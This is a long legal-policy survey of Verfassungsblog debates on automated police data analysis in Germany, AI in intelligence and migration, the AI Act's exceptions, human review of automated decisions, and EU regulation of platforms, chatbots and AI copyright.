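A strict threshold makes such searches rarer, but it does not protect the woman once a real danger exists. Excluding witnesses' data would prevent the link to her statement, but police would miss the occasional witness who is also an accomplice. The court's interim order for Hesse limited both when police could search and which data they could use. They needed facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious offence and that similar offences threatening life, limb or the state would follow. They also had to give written reasons and leave out telephone traffic data, so they could not have used the lists of phones.

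### The case for police use

Governments argue that police often already hold the information they need but cannot find it in time. Hesse's government justified its law partly by citing the serious problems in the flow of information that the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU had exposed. In court, the state governments added that investigations of terrorism and organised crime now involve more data, in more formats, than officers can search by conventional means under time pressure. The court accepted that automated analysis is suitable and necessary for preventing serious crime.

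Supporters therefore read the judgment as conditional permission. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, responded the same day by announcing a legal basis for the state's own analysis system. The BDK, an association of German detectives, also stressed that the court had declared analysis to prevent serious crime permissible. According to Verfassungsblog's *Palantir und digitale Souveränität* (2026), police have a practical reason to buy a finished product because their own IT has grown complex over many years. The post also warns that quick modernisation can make them dependent on one supplier.

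These arguments support better search tools more clearly than unlimited ones. The court needed to find only that a measure could help before calling it suitable, and the figure of 14,000 uses a year does not show how many crimes the software helped to prevent. The NSU case can also be used to argue against such tools, because investigators spent years suspecting the victims' families, and faster searches might have given them more material for the wrong theory.

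### Limits on the data, the tool or the occasion

In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) describes a wave of legislation by the federal and state governments since 2023. Bäuerle counts almost three dozen earlier decisions on the information powers of security agencies in which the court likewise required changes without rejecting the power altogether. Legislatures therefore have little reason to be cautious, since they can pass a broad power and narrow it later if they lose in court.

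Baden-Württemberg and North Rhine-Westphalia amended their police laws in November 2025 to allow or expand the use of Palantir's software. Verfassungsblog's *Patchwork Policing* (2025) argues that legislatures are extending AI-assisted policing without a coherent concept, which exposes fundamental rights to uneven and unnecessary risks. Some unevenness is normal in Germany because the states are mainly responsible for policing, and the 2023 judgment sets the same constitutional minimum for all of them. The new laws would be a more serious problem if they fell below that minimum.

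The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a Berlin organisation that litigates for civil rights, argues that laws passed in Hesse, Bavaria and elsewhere since the judgment do not meet the court's requirements. In July 2025, GFF lawyer Bijan Moini filed a complaint on behalf of eight people against Article 61a of Bavaria's police law (Moini's *Verfassungsbeschwerde* lists the challenged provisions). GFF's *Black box Palantir* objects that Bavarian police analyse data about people who have never been under suspicion, without transparency or protection against discrimination. A complaint against Hesse's revised law is also pending. In that case, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, submitted a statement by Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026), *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, which criticises open-ended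 methods, vague provisions and avoidable dependencies.

Verfassungsblog ran a symposium on these laws in August and September 2026. The contributions are mostly critical but differ on where to set the limits. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, want legislatures to choose more carefully which databases an analysis may use, and cannot see why they have made so little use of this option. Verfassungsblog's *Welche Daten?* (2024) had already called for an earlier federal draft to give uninvolved people stronger protection.

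Botta (2026) goes further in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*. Police merge the data of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before they run any analysis. Botta considers this a serious interference in its own right, and unconstitutional because the laws set neither retention periods nor conditions for storage. Hesse's interior minister had told the court in the earlier case that the platform regularly synchronises with its source databases and so follows their deletion deadlines. If it still does, that partly answers the objection about retention, but the pool still includes data on witnesses, who have given no cause for suspicion.

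Other authors focus on the software itself. Ulrich Kelber, Germany's former federal data protection commissioner, supports giving the police better technology but wants clear prohibitions and open systems that outsiders can inspect and that are subject only to European law (*Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, 2026). *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* (Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff, 2026) argues that replacing Palantir with a European supplier would not solve the problem, because proprietary software changes police work from within and its efficiency can remove bureaucratic delays that serve as a check on power. For example, officers who request a file from another department must explain why they want it, while a platform may show it to them at once. A legislature could restore that check by requiring written reasons, as the court did in its interim order.

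Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, adds that a parliament cannot hold a government to account for software that the parliament knows too little about. Open systems would help, and so might the AI Act. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, concludes that police analysis tools regularly count as high-risk AI, which brings them under the Act's documentation and oversight duties. These duties apply to the tool and do not determine how much danger must exist before police may search.

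In *Palantir als Türöffner für die Dystopie*, Singelnstein and Dankenbring (2026) are most concerned with what prompts a search. They fear that risk forecasts and mass analysis will extend police control to ever earlier stages, before any concrete danger exists. Singelnstein represented complainants against Hesse's law in the 2023 case and so took part in the dispute, but the judgment supports the post's concern about precautionary searches.

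The court's decisions on Hesse and Bavaria could settle much of this disagreement. If the court accepts Botta's view of the data pool, a law that allows unlimited storage will fail even if it sets a strict threshold for later searches. If the court examines only the searches, legislatures can still allow large pools as long as they restrict when or how police search them.

Federal police may get similar powers before those decisions arrive. Siegmund-Schultze (2026) reported in *Staat scannt Verhalten* that Germany's interior and justice ministers had agreed in March 2026 on more digital powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. GFF (2026) warned in April that the drafts would let authorities pass police data to private companies to train AI, without rules against leaks or manipulation. In late August, Rohrbach (2026) wrote in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen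 Zeitalters* that there were still no adequate answers on discrimination, human control or legal remedies.

### Intelligence services

The Bundestag has since passed a reform of the intelligence services that includes new powers to use AI. In *Intelligence services legislation to be reformed*, the German Federal Government justifies the bill by citing the worsening security situation. According to *Germany's Emerging Intelligence Governance Paradigm* (2026), the bill would also expand technical surveillance and make it easier for agencies to share data.

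Buchheim and Harnisch (2026), in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, argue that the legislature acted as if a sense of urgency excused it from established standards for responsible state decisions. They also find it hard to understand why the law restrains the foreign and domestic intelligence services differently, when the domestic service deserves closer control. Closer control seems right if the domestic service's work mainly affects people in Germany, who directly face the consequences of a false suspicion.

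The stakes resemble those in the police cases. Goll (2024) notes in *Algorithmische Aufklärung* that limited staff used to restrict how much data the intelligence services could evaluate, and that automated tools are meant to remove this limit. The Constitutional Court gave the same reason for demanding more than the ordinary rules on data reuse, which date from a time when people did most of the work of linking data. But the services face fewer outside constraints than the police, because the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security.

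### Who may set the limits

One of the main disputes in Verfassungsblog's December 2024 symposium on security law was whether the EU may legislate in this area. The EU treaties leave law and order and national security to the member states, and the EU based the AI Act on its powers over the internal market and data protection. Yet Thönnes notes in the introduction that some of the Act's bans work like intervention thresholds, because they determine when police may use a system.

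In Verfassungsblog's *KI im Einsatz für die Sicherheit* (2024), Bettina Schöndorf-Haubold and Christopher Giogios defend the EU's authority. They argue that police forces that exchange data across borders need common minimum standards, that fundamental rights need protection, and that the AI Act leaves member states room for their own rules. Other contributors criticize this leeway. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the exception for national security is broader than EU case law permits. The EU Court of Justice limited such exceptions to purely governmental activity in its 2020 ruling *La Quadrature du Net*, but the AI Act's exception applies regardless of who carries out the activity.

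One weakness of this argument is that the 2020 case was about the reach of an existing privacy directive, and the EU does not have to extend every new law as far as its powers allow. Vogiatzoglou is more persuasive on how the exception will work in practice. National security and public security overlap, most obviously in terrorism cases, and a system that serves both an intelligence service and the police must comply with the Act. To avoid the Act, a supplier would have to build a separate version for intelligence services, which may not be profitable. Data protection law and the Charter can still apply when the data come from private companies or the police.

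No court has settled how far the exception reaches. The deadline for member states to challenge the Act directly has passed, so a national court would probably have to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The best test would be a case about software that a private company supplies to both police and an intelligence service.

### Live facial recognition

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The AI Act bans police from doing this live in public spaces, with three exceptions (Article 5(1)(h)). They may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious offences. They normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first. The Act allows police to search recorded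 footage in this way but classes it as high-risk.

Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas argue in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) that the ban is ineffective because it still allows broad use. Johanna Hahn, in *Ein Anfang, mehr nicht* (2024), describes the rules as setting only the outer limits on what police may do. Hahn's description fits the Act better, since its exceptions do not themselves authorise any police force to use live recognition. A state that wants to allow such use must pass its own law, which can be stricter than the Act (Article 5(5)). Police use will therefore be as broad as Giannini and Tas warn only where national parliaments permit most of what the Act allows.

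According to Thönnes, Hahn also finds the logic of the rules unconvincing. The distinction between live and recorded images is a good reason to doubt it, because police who identify everyone at a demonstration from a recording the next day learn as much about the participants' politics as they would have by identifying them live.

### Migration and asylum

Exceptions matter even more at the border, where the people affected often have little power to challenge a decision. Evelien Brouwer, in *EU's AI Act and Migration Control* (2024), criticises the wide discretion that national and EU agencies have to experiment with AI on migrants. The Act also exempts, until 2030, large migration databases that are already in use, and does too little about systems that predict migration or help decide where refugees resettle. Niovi Vavoula's *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders*, also on Verfassungsblog,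 focuses on secrecy. Providers can mostly assess their own systems and are exempt from many transparency duties, so outside groups and authorities may both miss a fault.

As a remedy, Brouwer relies on general fundamental rights law, which still applies alongside the Act, while Vavoula wants stronger oversight and higher standards. Vavoula's approach seems more useful to asylum seekers who do not know that software played a part in their case, since they can hardly sue over it.

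Verfassungsblog's *Invisible by Design* (2026) argues that even full compliance with the AI Act would fail trans asylum seekers, because the Act regulates what a system produces, while the harm comes from the assumption that everyone fits one of two fixed categories. For example, a program might correctly report that an applicant's passport and application form show different sexes, but an official may take the difference as a sign of fraud.

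The Act requires more than the argument implies. Providers of high-risk systems must also examine their data for bias and document their assumptions about what the data represent (Article 10). These duties may not help if the asylum authority insists on two categories, because the provider can document that choice but not change it.

### Whether human review changes the outcome

Most of these systems leave the final decision to a person, at least formally. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them (Article 22 GDPR). For a long time it was unclear whether an organisation could avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on the automated result.

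The EU Court of Justice narrowed that loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had rejected a loan applicant after SCHUFA supplied a negative score, and SCHUFA refused to explain in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the lender usually does not know how the score was calculated.

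Under the ruling, the score's influence matters more than whether a person is involved. This partly addresses the concern about empty oversight in *A Warm Body in the Loop*. But the ruling does not directly cover the police, who fall under a separate directive with a similar ban. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether a match that leads officers to watch or question someone also counts as a decision. In the same Verfassungsblog symposium, Lena Leffer warns that banks' software for detecting money laundering mostly escapes the high-risk rules, although its false alarms can place innocent customers under suspicion.

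The AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate (Article 14(5)), even though a mistaken match can lead to arrest or deportation.

Some evidence suggests that human review can work. In a 2022 judgment on airline passenger data (C-817/19), the Court of Justice noted that human reviewers had rejected the automated matches for at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019. Officials therefore do not always defer to a machine, but this one was usually wrong, which may have made them more sceptical. Reviewers of a more accurate system could become less attentive and miss its rarer mistakes.

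Better evidence would come from having two groups of officers assess the same cases, with only one group seeing the software's result, and comparing both groups' assessments with what investigators later established. Police could also publish how many matches their officers reject and how many people they wrongly investigate after accepting a match.

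## Who should control platforms and the makers of generative AI?

Fundamental rights directly bind a police force but generally not a private company, even one that decides what hundreds of millions of people see on their phones. Verfassungsblog has run four symposia on what the law should do about this kind of power.

The first, with the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, ran from 30 August to 7 September 2021. Contributors considered whether the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), then both bills, were suitable tools for limiting private power. The DMA sets competition rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses can hardly avoid. Richter, Straub and Tuchtfeld (2021) collected the posts in *To Break Up or Regulate Big Tech?* The second, held in autumn 2022 with the DSA Observatory, a research project in Amsterdam, covered enforcement and users'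 access to justice. Van Hoboken, Quintais and colleagues (2023) published it as *Putting the Digital Services Act into Practice*. The third compared US and EU law on copyright and platforms, and Quintais (2024) edited the resulting book, *From the DMCA to the DSA*. The fourth, "Musk, Power, and the EU", ran in early 2025, as the new US administration took office. Verfassungsblog closed it by asking whether the EU can resist American plutocratic power. Some of the same Amsterdam researchers wrote for or edited the first three, so agreement among those posts is slightly weaker evidence than it appears.

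### A constitution for platforms

Digital constitutionalism is the view that constitutional ideas such as rights, due process and limits on power should also bind private companies that hold power online. Giovanni De Gregorio and Oreste Pollicino argue for it in Verfassungsblog's *The European Constitutional Road to Address Platform Power* (2021). Around the turn of the century, American and European lawmakers shielded online intermediaries from most liability for what their users posted. Some of those companies now write speech rules, enforce them and weigh one user's rights against another's, much as a court would.

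Courts can respond by applying fundamental rights between private parties, which is known as "horizontal effect". Italian and German courts have done so when platforms excluded political parties or politicians. But courts act only after the event, and almost any private dispute can look like a clash of rights, so the results are hard to predict. De Gregorio and Pollicino therefore also want legislatures to write procedures into law, and they see the DSA's duties to explain removals and assess risks as an example.

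Giancarlo Frosio and Christophe Geiger go further in Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Digital Constitution* (2024). They regard the DSA as a milestone towards a constitution for online governance and draw ten principles from it. Platforms should not rely on filters alone, and a person should review any content that is not manifestly illegal. A reported post should stay online during the review, and the platform should not be liable for it in that time. For content that is harmful but legal, they prefer warnings and counter-speech to deletion. They also want an EU body to settle borderline cases, perhaps with an ombudsperson to represent users, and with courts still available. The DSA contains no such body and does not guarantee immunity during a review, so the ten principles are partly proposals for future legislation.

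In the 2021 symposium, Alexander Peukert pointed out that the bill regulated how platforms apply and enforce their speech rules but left them free to decide what those rules say. The final Article 14(4) has the same structure. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it would treat "Antifa content" on Instagram and Facebook as risky and more liable to sanctions. Procedural safeguards, such as publishing the rule, applying it consistently, giving reasons for each removal and hearing every complaint, would leave such a rule in place. The courts would have to decide whether "due regard" for freedom of expression forbids the rule itself. *Don't say Antifa!*, a Verfassungsblog post from May 2026, argues that EU platform regulation can respond better than German courts, which examine one case at a time.

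The procedures also need independent people to run them. Users can take a dispute to a certified body outside the courts, at the platform's expense. The Irish regulator certified one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, as independent. However, *Vying for the Scales*, published on Verfassungsblog in March 2025, points to the centre's financial and structural ties to Meta.

### The objection to treating companies like states

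In the 2021 symposium, Hannah Ruschemeier rejected the comparison between platforms and states because platforms have concentrated power but no monopoly on force. In Ruschemeier's view, binding platforms directly to fundamental rights would give them a legitimacy they should not have. The DSA's risk assessments have a similar flaw, because a company that identifies its own risks and chooses its own remedies largely regulates itself. Ruschemeier would have preferred concrete duties, such as hiring enough moderators, and stronger public authorities to enforce them.

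Meta's Oversight Board, a panel the company set up to review its moderation decisions, illustrates this worry. In a Verfassungsblog post of February 2021, Lorenzo Gradoni compared the board's first decisions to *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the US Supreme Court claimed the power to review legislation. Lucas Henrique Muniz da Conceição gives a more sober account in Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022). Meta ran a system called cross-check, which sent posts by influential users to human reviewers and often left them online in the meantime. When the board asked for the system's error rates in 2021, Meta did not provide them and said that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions. Leaked documents then showed that the system had covered 5.8 million users by 2020.

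The board responded with 32 recommendations, but it had learned the scale of the system from a whistle-blower. It used the vocabulary of a court but lacked a court's power to compel evidence. Its choice of cases was also lopsided. Europe and North America accounted for 53 percent of its decisions, and Central and South Asia for 13 percent, although Facebook had about as many users in South Asia alone as in Europe and North America combined.

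Muniz da Conceição nevertheless defends constitutional language in Verfassungsblog's *Private Power, Public Values* (2026), because governments can also threaten constitutional values. The example is Anthropic, which refused the US military unrestricted use of its AI tools, citing concerns about domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which cut it off from businesses that work with the military. Muniz da Conceição argues that both private and public power need structured accountability, and does not conclude that people should trust Anthropic, since companies may put business first when nobody holds them to account.

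That is a good reply to anyone who thinks state control is always the safe option. *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, a journal article, adds that many critics have understood only part of what the movement includes. Neither text quite answers Ruschemeier's point that a company gains standing from the judge-like tasks the law gives it. A legislator could meet this objection, without settling the argument over the word, by giving a public body the final decision on hard cases, which Frosio and Geiger also want.

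### The business model and the size of the companies

Sebastian Becker Castellaro and Jan Penfrat think the constitutional debate focuses on the wrong issues. Their 2022 Verfassungsblog post, *The DSA fails to reign in the most harmful digital platform businesses*, draws on the experience of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a civil liberties network that had spent three years lobbying on the law. The site's current conflict-of-interest rule would probably exclude such a post, which would be a loss because it explains in useful detail how the law was drafted.

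They are relieved that the DSA kept the ban on general monitoring and left out the 24-hour removal deadlines that some politicians wanted. But they argue that the law concentrates on who must delete what, and by when, while harmful content spreads because platforms earn money from attention and from advertising based on surveillance. The DSA touches this business only at the edges:

- Article 25 bans manipulative design on online platforms but excludes practices that the GDPR already covers, and therefore consent pop-ups for data collection.
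- Article 26 bans platforms from using sensitive data to target advertisements at their own users, but it does not cover advertisements that the same companies place on other websites.
- An advertiser who may not target pregnant women may still be able to target people interested in baby toys.

The first gap is mainly one of enforcement, since a deceptive pop-up can still violate the GDPR. The third is narrower than it looks, because the EU Court of Justice held in August 2022 (C-184/20) that data which indirectly reveal sensitive facts also count as sensitive. The second gap is harder to close without a new law.

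A more drastic answer is to make the companies smaller. In the 2021 symposium, Jens-Uwe Franck and Martin Peitz argued for tougher merger control and for a power to force companies to sell parts of their business, if necessary without proof that they had broken the law. Rules of conduct, by contrast, need permanent supervision. When Google bought Fitbit, for example, it promised not to use the fitness trackers' data for advertising, and somebody has to keep checking that it doesn't. Franck and Peitz compare such rules to lifelong medication and a break-up to surgery. They expect more innovation from a fragmented market but present this as a working hypothesis.

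In the same volume, Ilaria Buri and Joris van Hoboken raise another concern about size, that regulation itself may favour the largest companies. The Commission had estimated that uniform rules would save a medium-sized firm about €400,000 a year if it operated in three member states and €4 million if in ten. But the estimate left out the cost of out-of-court disputes, and large platforms can spread the cost of moderators and software over far more users. A break-up would reduce that advantage, but it would not remove the incentive that worries Becker Castellaro and Penfrat, because an independent Instagram would still sell advertising and want people to keep scrolling.

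### The Commission as enforcer

The DSA requires the national authorities that enforce it to act with "complete independence" (Article 50), but it does not require this of the Commission, which supervises the largest platforms. Jan-Ole Harfst, Tobias Mast and Wolfgang Schulz call for this to change in Verfassungsblog's *Independence as a Desideratum* (2025). The Commission negotiates trade deals, proposes laws and answers to Parliament, so it has reasons to be harsh or lenient that are unrelated to the case it is deciding.

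They give an example of each. In 2024 Thierry Breton, the commissioner then responsible, publicly warned Elon Musk about the DSA before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. In 2025, according to press reports, the Commission was weighing the risk of antagonising Trump as it considered fining X. Buri had predicted this kind of conflict in Verfassungsblog's *A Regulator Caught Between Conflicting Policy Objectives* (2022). He pointed out that the Court of Justice had twice struck down the Commission's decisions on data transfers to the United States because they did not adequately protect people's rights.

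The Commission did not ask for the job. Its 2020 bill gave national authorities the leading role, and the member states changed this in 2021, partly because they distrusted Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, to act against them. Sending the cases back to national capitals would bring that problem back. Harfst, Mast and Schulz discuss three other options:

| Option | Advantage | Difficulty |
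| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected unit inside the Commission, like the statistics office Eurostat | Keeps the experienced staff and may need no change to the DSA | The Commission still controls budget and appointments |
| New EU agency | Designed for this one task | EU case law limits how much discretion an agency may receive |
| New independent body, on the model of the European Central Bank | Greatest freedom to design safeguards | Needs the most legislation, and the result is uncertain |

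Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, has asked whether one independent agency should take over enforcement of the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act. For the DSA, a protected unit seems the sensible first step because it could start soonest. It would have to publish its reasons for closing cases as well as for opening them, because outsiders could not detect political leniency otherwise.

### What enforcement has achieved so far

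In a DSA case, the Commission usually issues preliminary findings, and the company may reply. Only a later decision can establish a violation and impose a fine, and most of the major cases have not yet reached that stage.

| Date | Company | Subject | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Meta | Reporting illegal content and contesting moderation | Commission accepted commitments in November 2026 |
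| December 2025 | X | Misleading verification badge, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook | Preliminary findings |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | Counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products | €550 million fine |
| December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary findings |

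*AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) calls the July penalty the largest under the DSA until then. EU Reporter (2025) carried the October findings in which the Commission also accused Meta and TikTok of obstructing researchers. Meta's later promises, which the Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, are an ordinary success for procedural rules because they should make it easier for users to report a post or contest a removal.

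The cases on design matter more for the argument about business models. On 6 February 2026 the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. PPC Land reports that its findings against Meta in July were nearly identical. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make recommendations depend less on engagement. Becker Castellaro and Penfrat did not expect the DSA to reach this far. If the findings stand, the DSA's general duties to assess and reduce risks will have affected business models built on holding users' attention more than its specific rules on advertising have.

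The findings against Meta may not survive. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) considers their legal basis contestable and sees them as mainly strategic and symbolic. *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being*, published on Verfassungsblog in March 2026, is more hopeful but says that regulators and platforms need a version of "well-being" that they can measure. This seems right, because without a measure, a platform can add a screen-time reminder that everyone dismisses and say that it has reduced the risk. The Commission could ask for an experiment that switches autoplay off by default for some users and compares their sleep and time on the app with those of other users.

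The scam case is the best evidence yet on whether procedure limits power. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of deceptive advertisements drew billions of views in the EU, and the risk stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments. If that is correct, Meta wrote four reports without solving the problem. Ruschemeier had warned of this in 2021. Yet the reports gave the Commission a written record to use against the company, so the procedure has some value when an authority is willing to act on it.

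The record on independence is mixed. The fine for X came five months after Harfst, Mast and Schulz warned that trade pressure might stop enforcement, and shows that enforcement against US companies did not stop. But the much larger fine went to a Chinese-owned marketplace. The two violations were very different, so the amounts don't prove bias, and nobody outside the Commission can tell whether politics reduced X's fine.

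Courts can hold platforms liable without the Commission's involvement. According to *Dein Algorithmus, dein Problem?*, published on Verfassungsblog in July 2026, the Court of Justice has ruled that a platform which distributes content through a recommendation algorithm is no longer a neutral intermediary and loses its protection from liability. Victims of illegal posts may find it much easier to sue platforms as a result. The risk, which Peukert also raised about the DSA bill, is that platforms that fear liability will delete lawful posts as well.

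### Chatbots between two laws

The EU adopted the DSA a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The law fits such products badly because it regulates services that store or find other people's content, not chatbots that write their own. *Beyond Intermediaries*, published on Verfassungsblog in April 2026, describes the resulting gap. When Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, generated illegal content that spread on X, the Commission could act against X as a platform but not necessarily against Grok.

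*Searching for Answers*, published there in February 2026, proposes a way to close part of the gap. OpenAI had disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, well above the DSA's threshold of 45 million. The post argues that the feature works as a search engine, even though it returns a written answer instead of a list of links. This is convincing when ChatGPT searches the web to answer a question, but less so when a user asks for a poem or for advice about a divorce. The Commission would have to decide which parts of ChatGPT count as a search engine.

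The AI Act covers the underlying models, and the main guide to the duties it imposes is a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code with more than 1,400 participants from industry, research, civil society and rights holders, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. Six days later, *The GPAI Code of Practice* on Verfassungsblog argued that the code's success would depend on whether it reduced the burden on companies and gave them legal certainty. The post added that the code could become a benchmark even if some companies refused to sign.

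By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral had signed the code of practice, xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had declined. Signatories have the same legal duties as other companies but can point to the code to show compliance, while the others must show that they meet the Act by other adequate means (Articles 53 and 55). The Commission has been able to fine both kinds of company since August 2026. The code therefore binds indirectly, because a regulator judging Meta's alternative will almost certainly compare it with what Meta's competitors agreed to do.

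Voluntary arrangements can also be too binding. During the pandemic, the Commission "asked" platforms to report on their measures against disinformation. Peukert recalls that Facebook announced in February 2021 that it would remove claims that the virus was man-made, then reversed this policy in May, while investigations into the origin of COVID-19 were still open. No law had required the removals, so it was unclear whom a user could have sued. The code for AI models is safer in this respect because it is based on a published law.

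### Copyright as a means of control

In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian press publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced its articles and communicated them to the public without permission. A Hungarian court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice in 2025. *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU*, published on Verfassungsblog in July 2025, called it the first groundbreaking AI copyright case to reach that court and expected the judgment to set the framework for the whole EU.

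Copying articles to train a model is a separate act from giving a user an answer that closely follows one of them. EU law permits some copying for automated analysis unless the rights holder has objected, so the court could allow the training and still forbid the answer. If it forbids both, developers will need many more licences, which Google can afford more easily than a start-up.

The case also shows the kind of private enforcement that has been missing from the DSA debate. Rupprecht Podszun argued in the 2021 symposium that competitors and customers should help to enforce the DMA, because private power "needs to be cured with private empowerment". Copyright already works this way, so the publisher could sue Google without waiting for the Commission. But a reader who gets a false summary of the news has no copyright to enforce. Frosio and Geiger also warn that excessive protection of intellectual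 property can restrict access to information.

### A chatbot on a court's website

In early 2026 the Czech Constitutional Court put an AI chatbot on its website. The chatbot answers questions asked in ordinary language by combining the court's past decisions. *Giving Answers, Raising Questions*, published on Verfassungsblog in March 2026, argues that this adds a layer of interpretation between the court and the public, because the chatbot selects the cases, summarises their meaning and applies them to a concrete question.

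Suppose a tenant asks a court's chatbot whether a landlord may enter the flat without notice. The chatbot finds three decisions, leaves out a fourth that made an exception for emergencies, and answers no. No judge has said this, but the answer appears under the court's name, and the tenant may act on it. An ordinary search would have listed the decisions, which is harder to use but makes it clearer that someone still has to interpret them.

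The AI Act probably imposes few duties on such a tool. Its high-risk category covers systems that help judges to research and apply the law, and a chatbot for the public does not obviously belong there, so the main duty is the transparency rule for chatbots. The court can control the chatbot more closely than the Act requires. It knows its own case law better than any regulator does, and its staff could regularly ask the chatbot difficult questions, compare the answers with the judgments and publish the errors.
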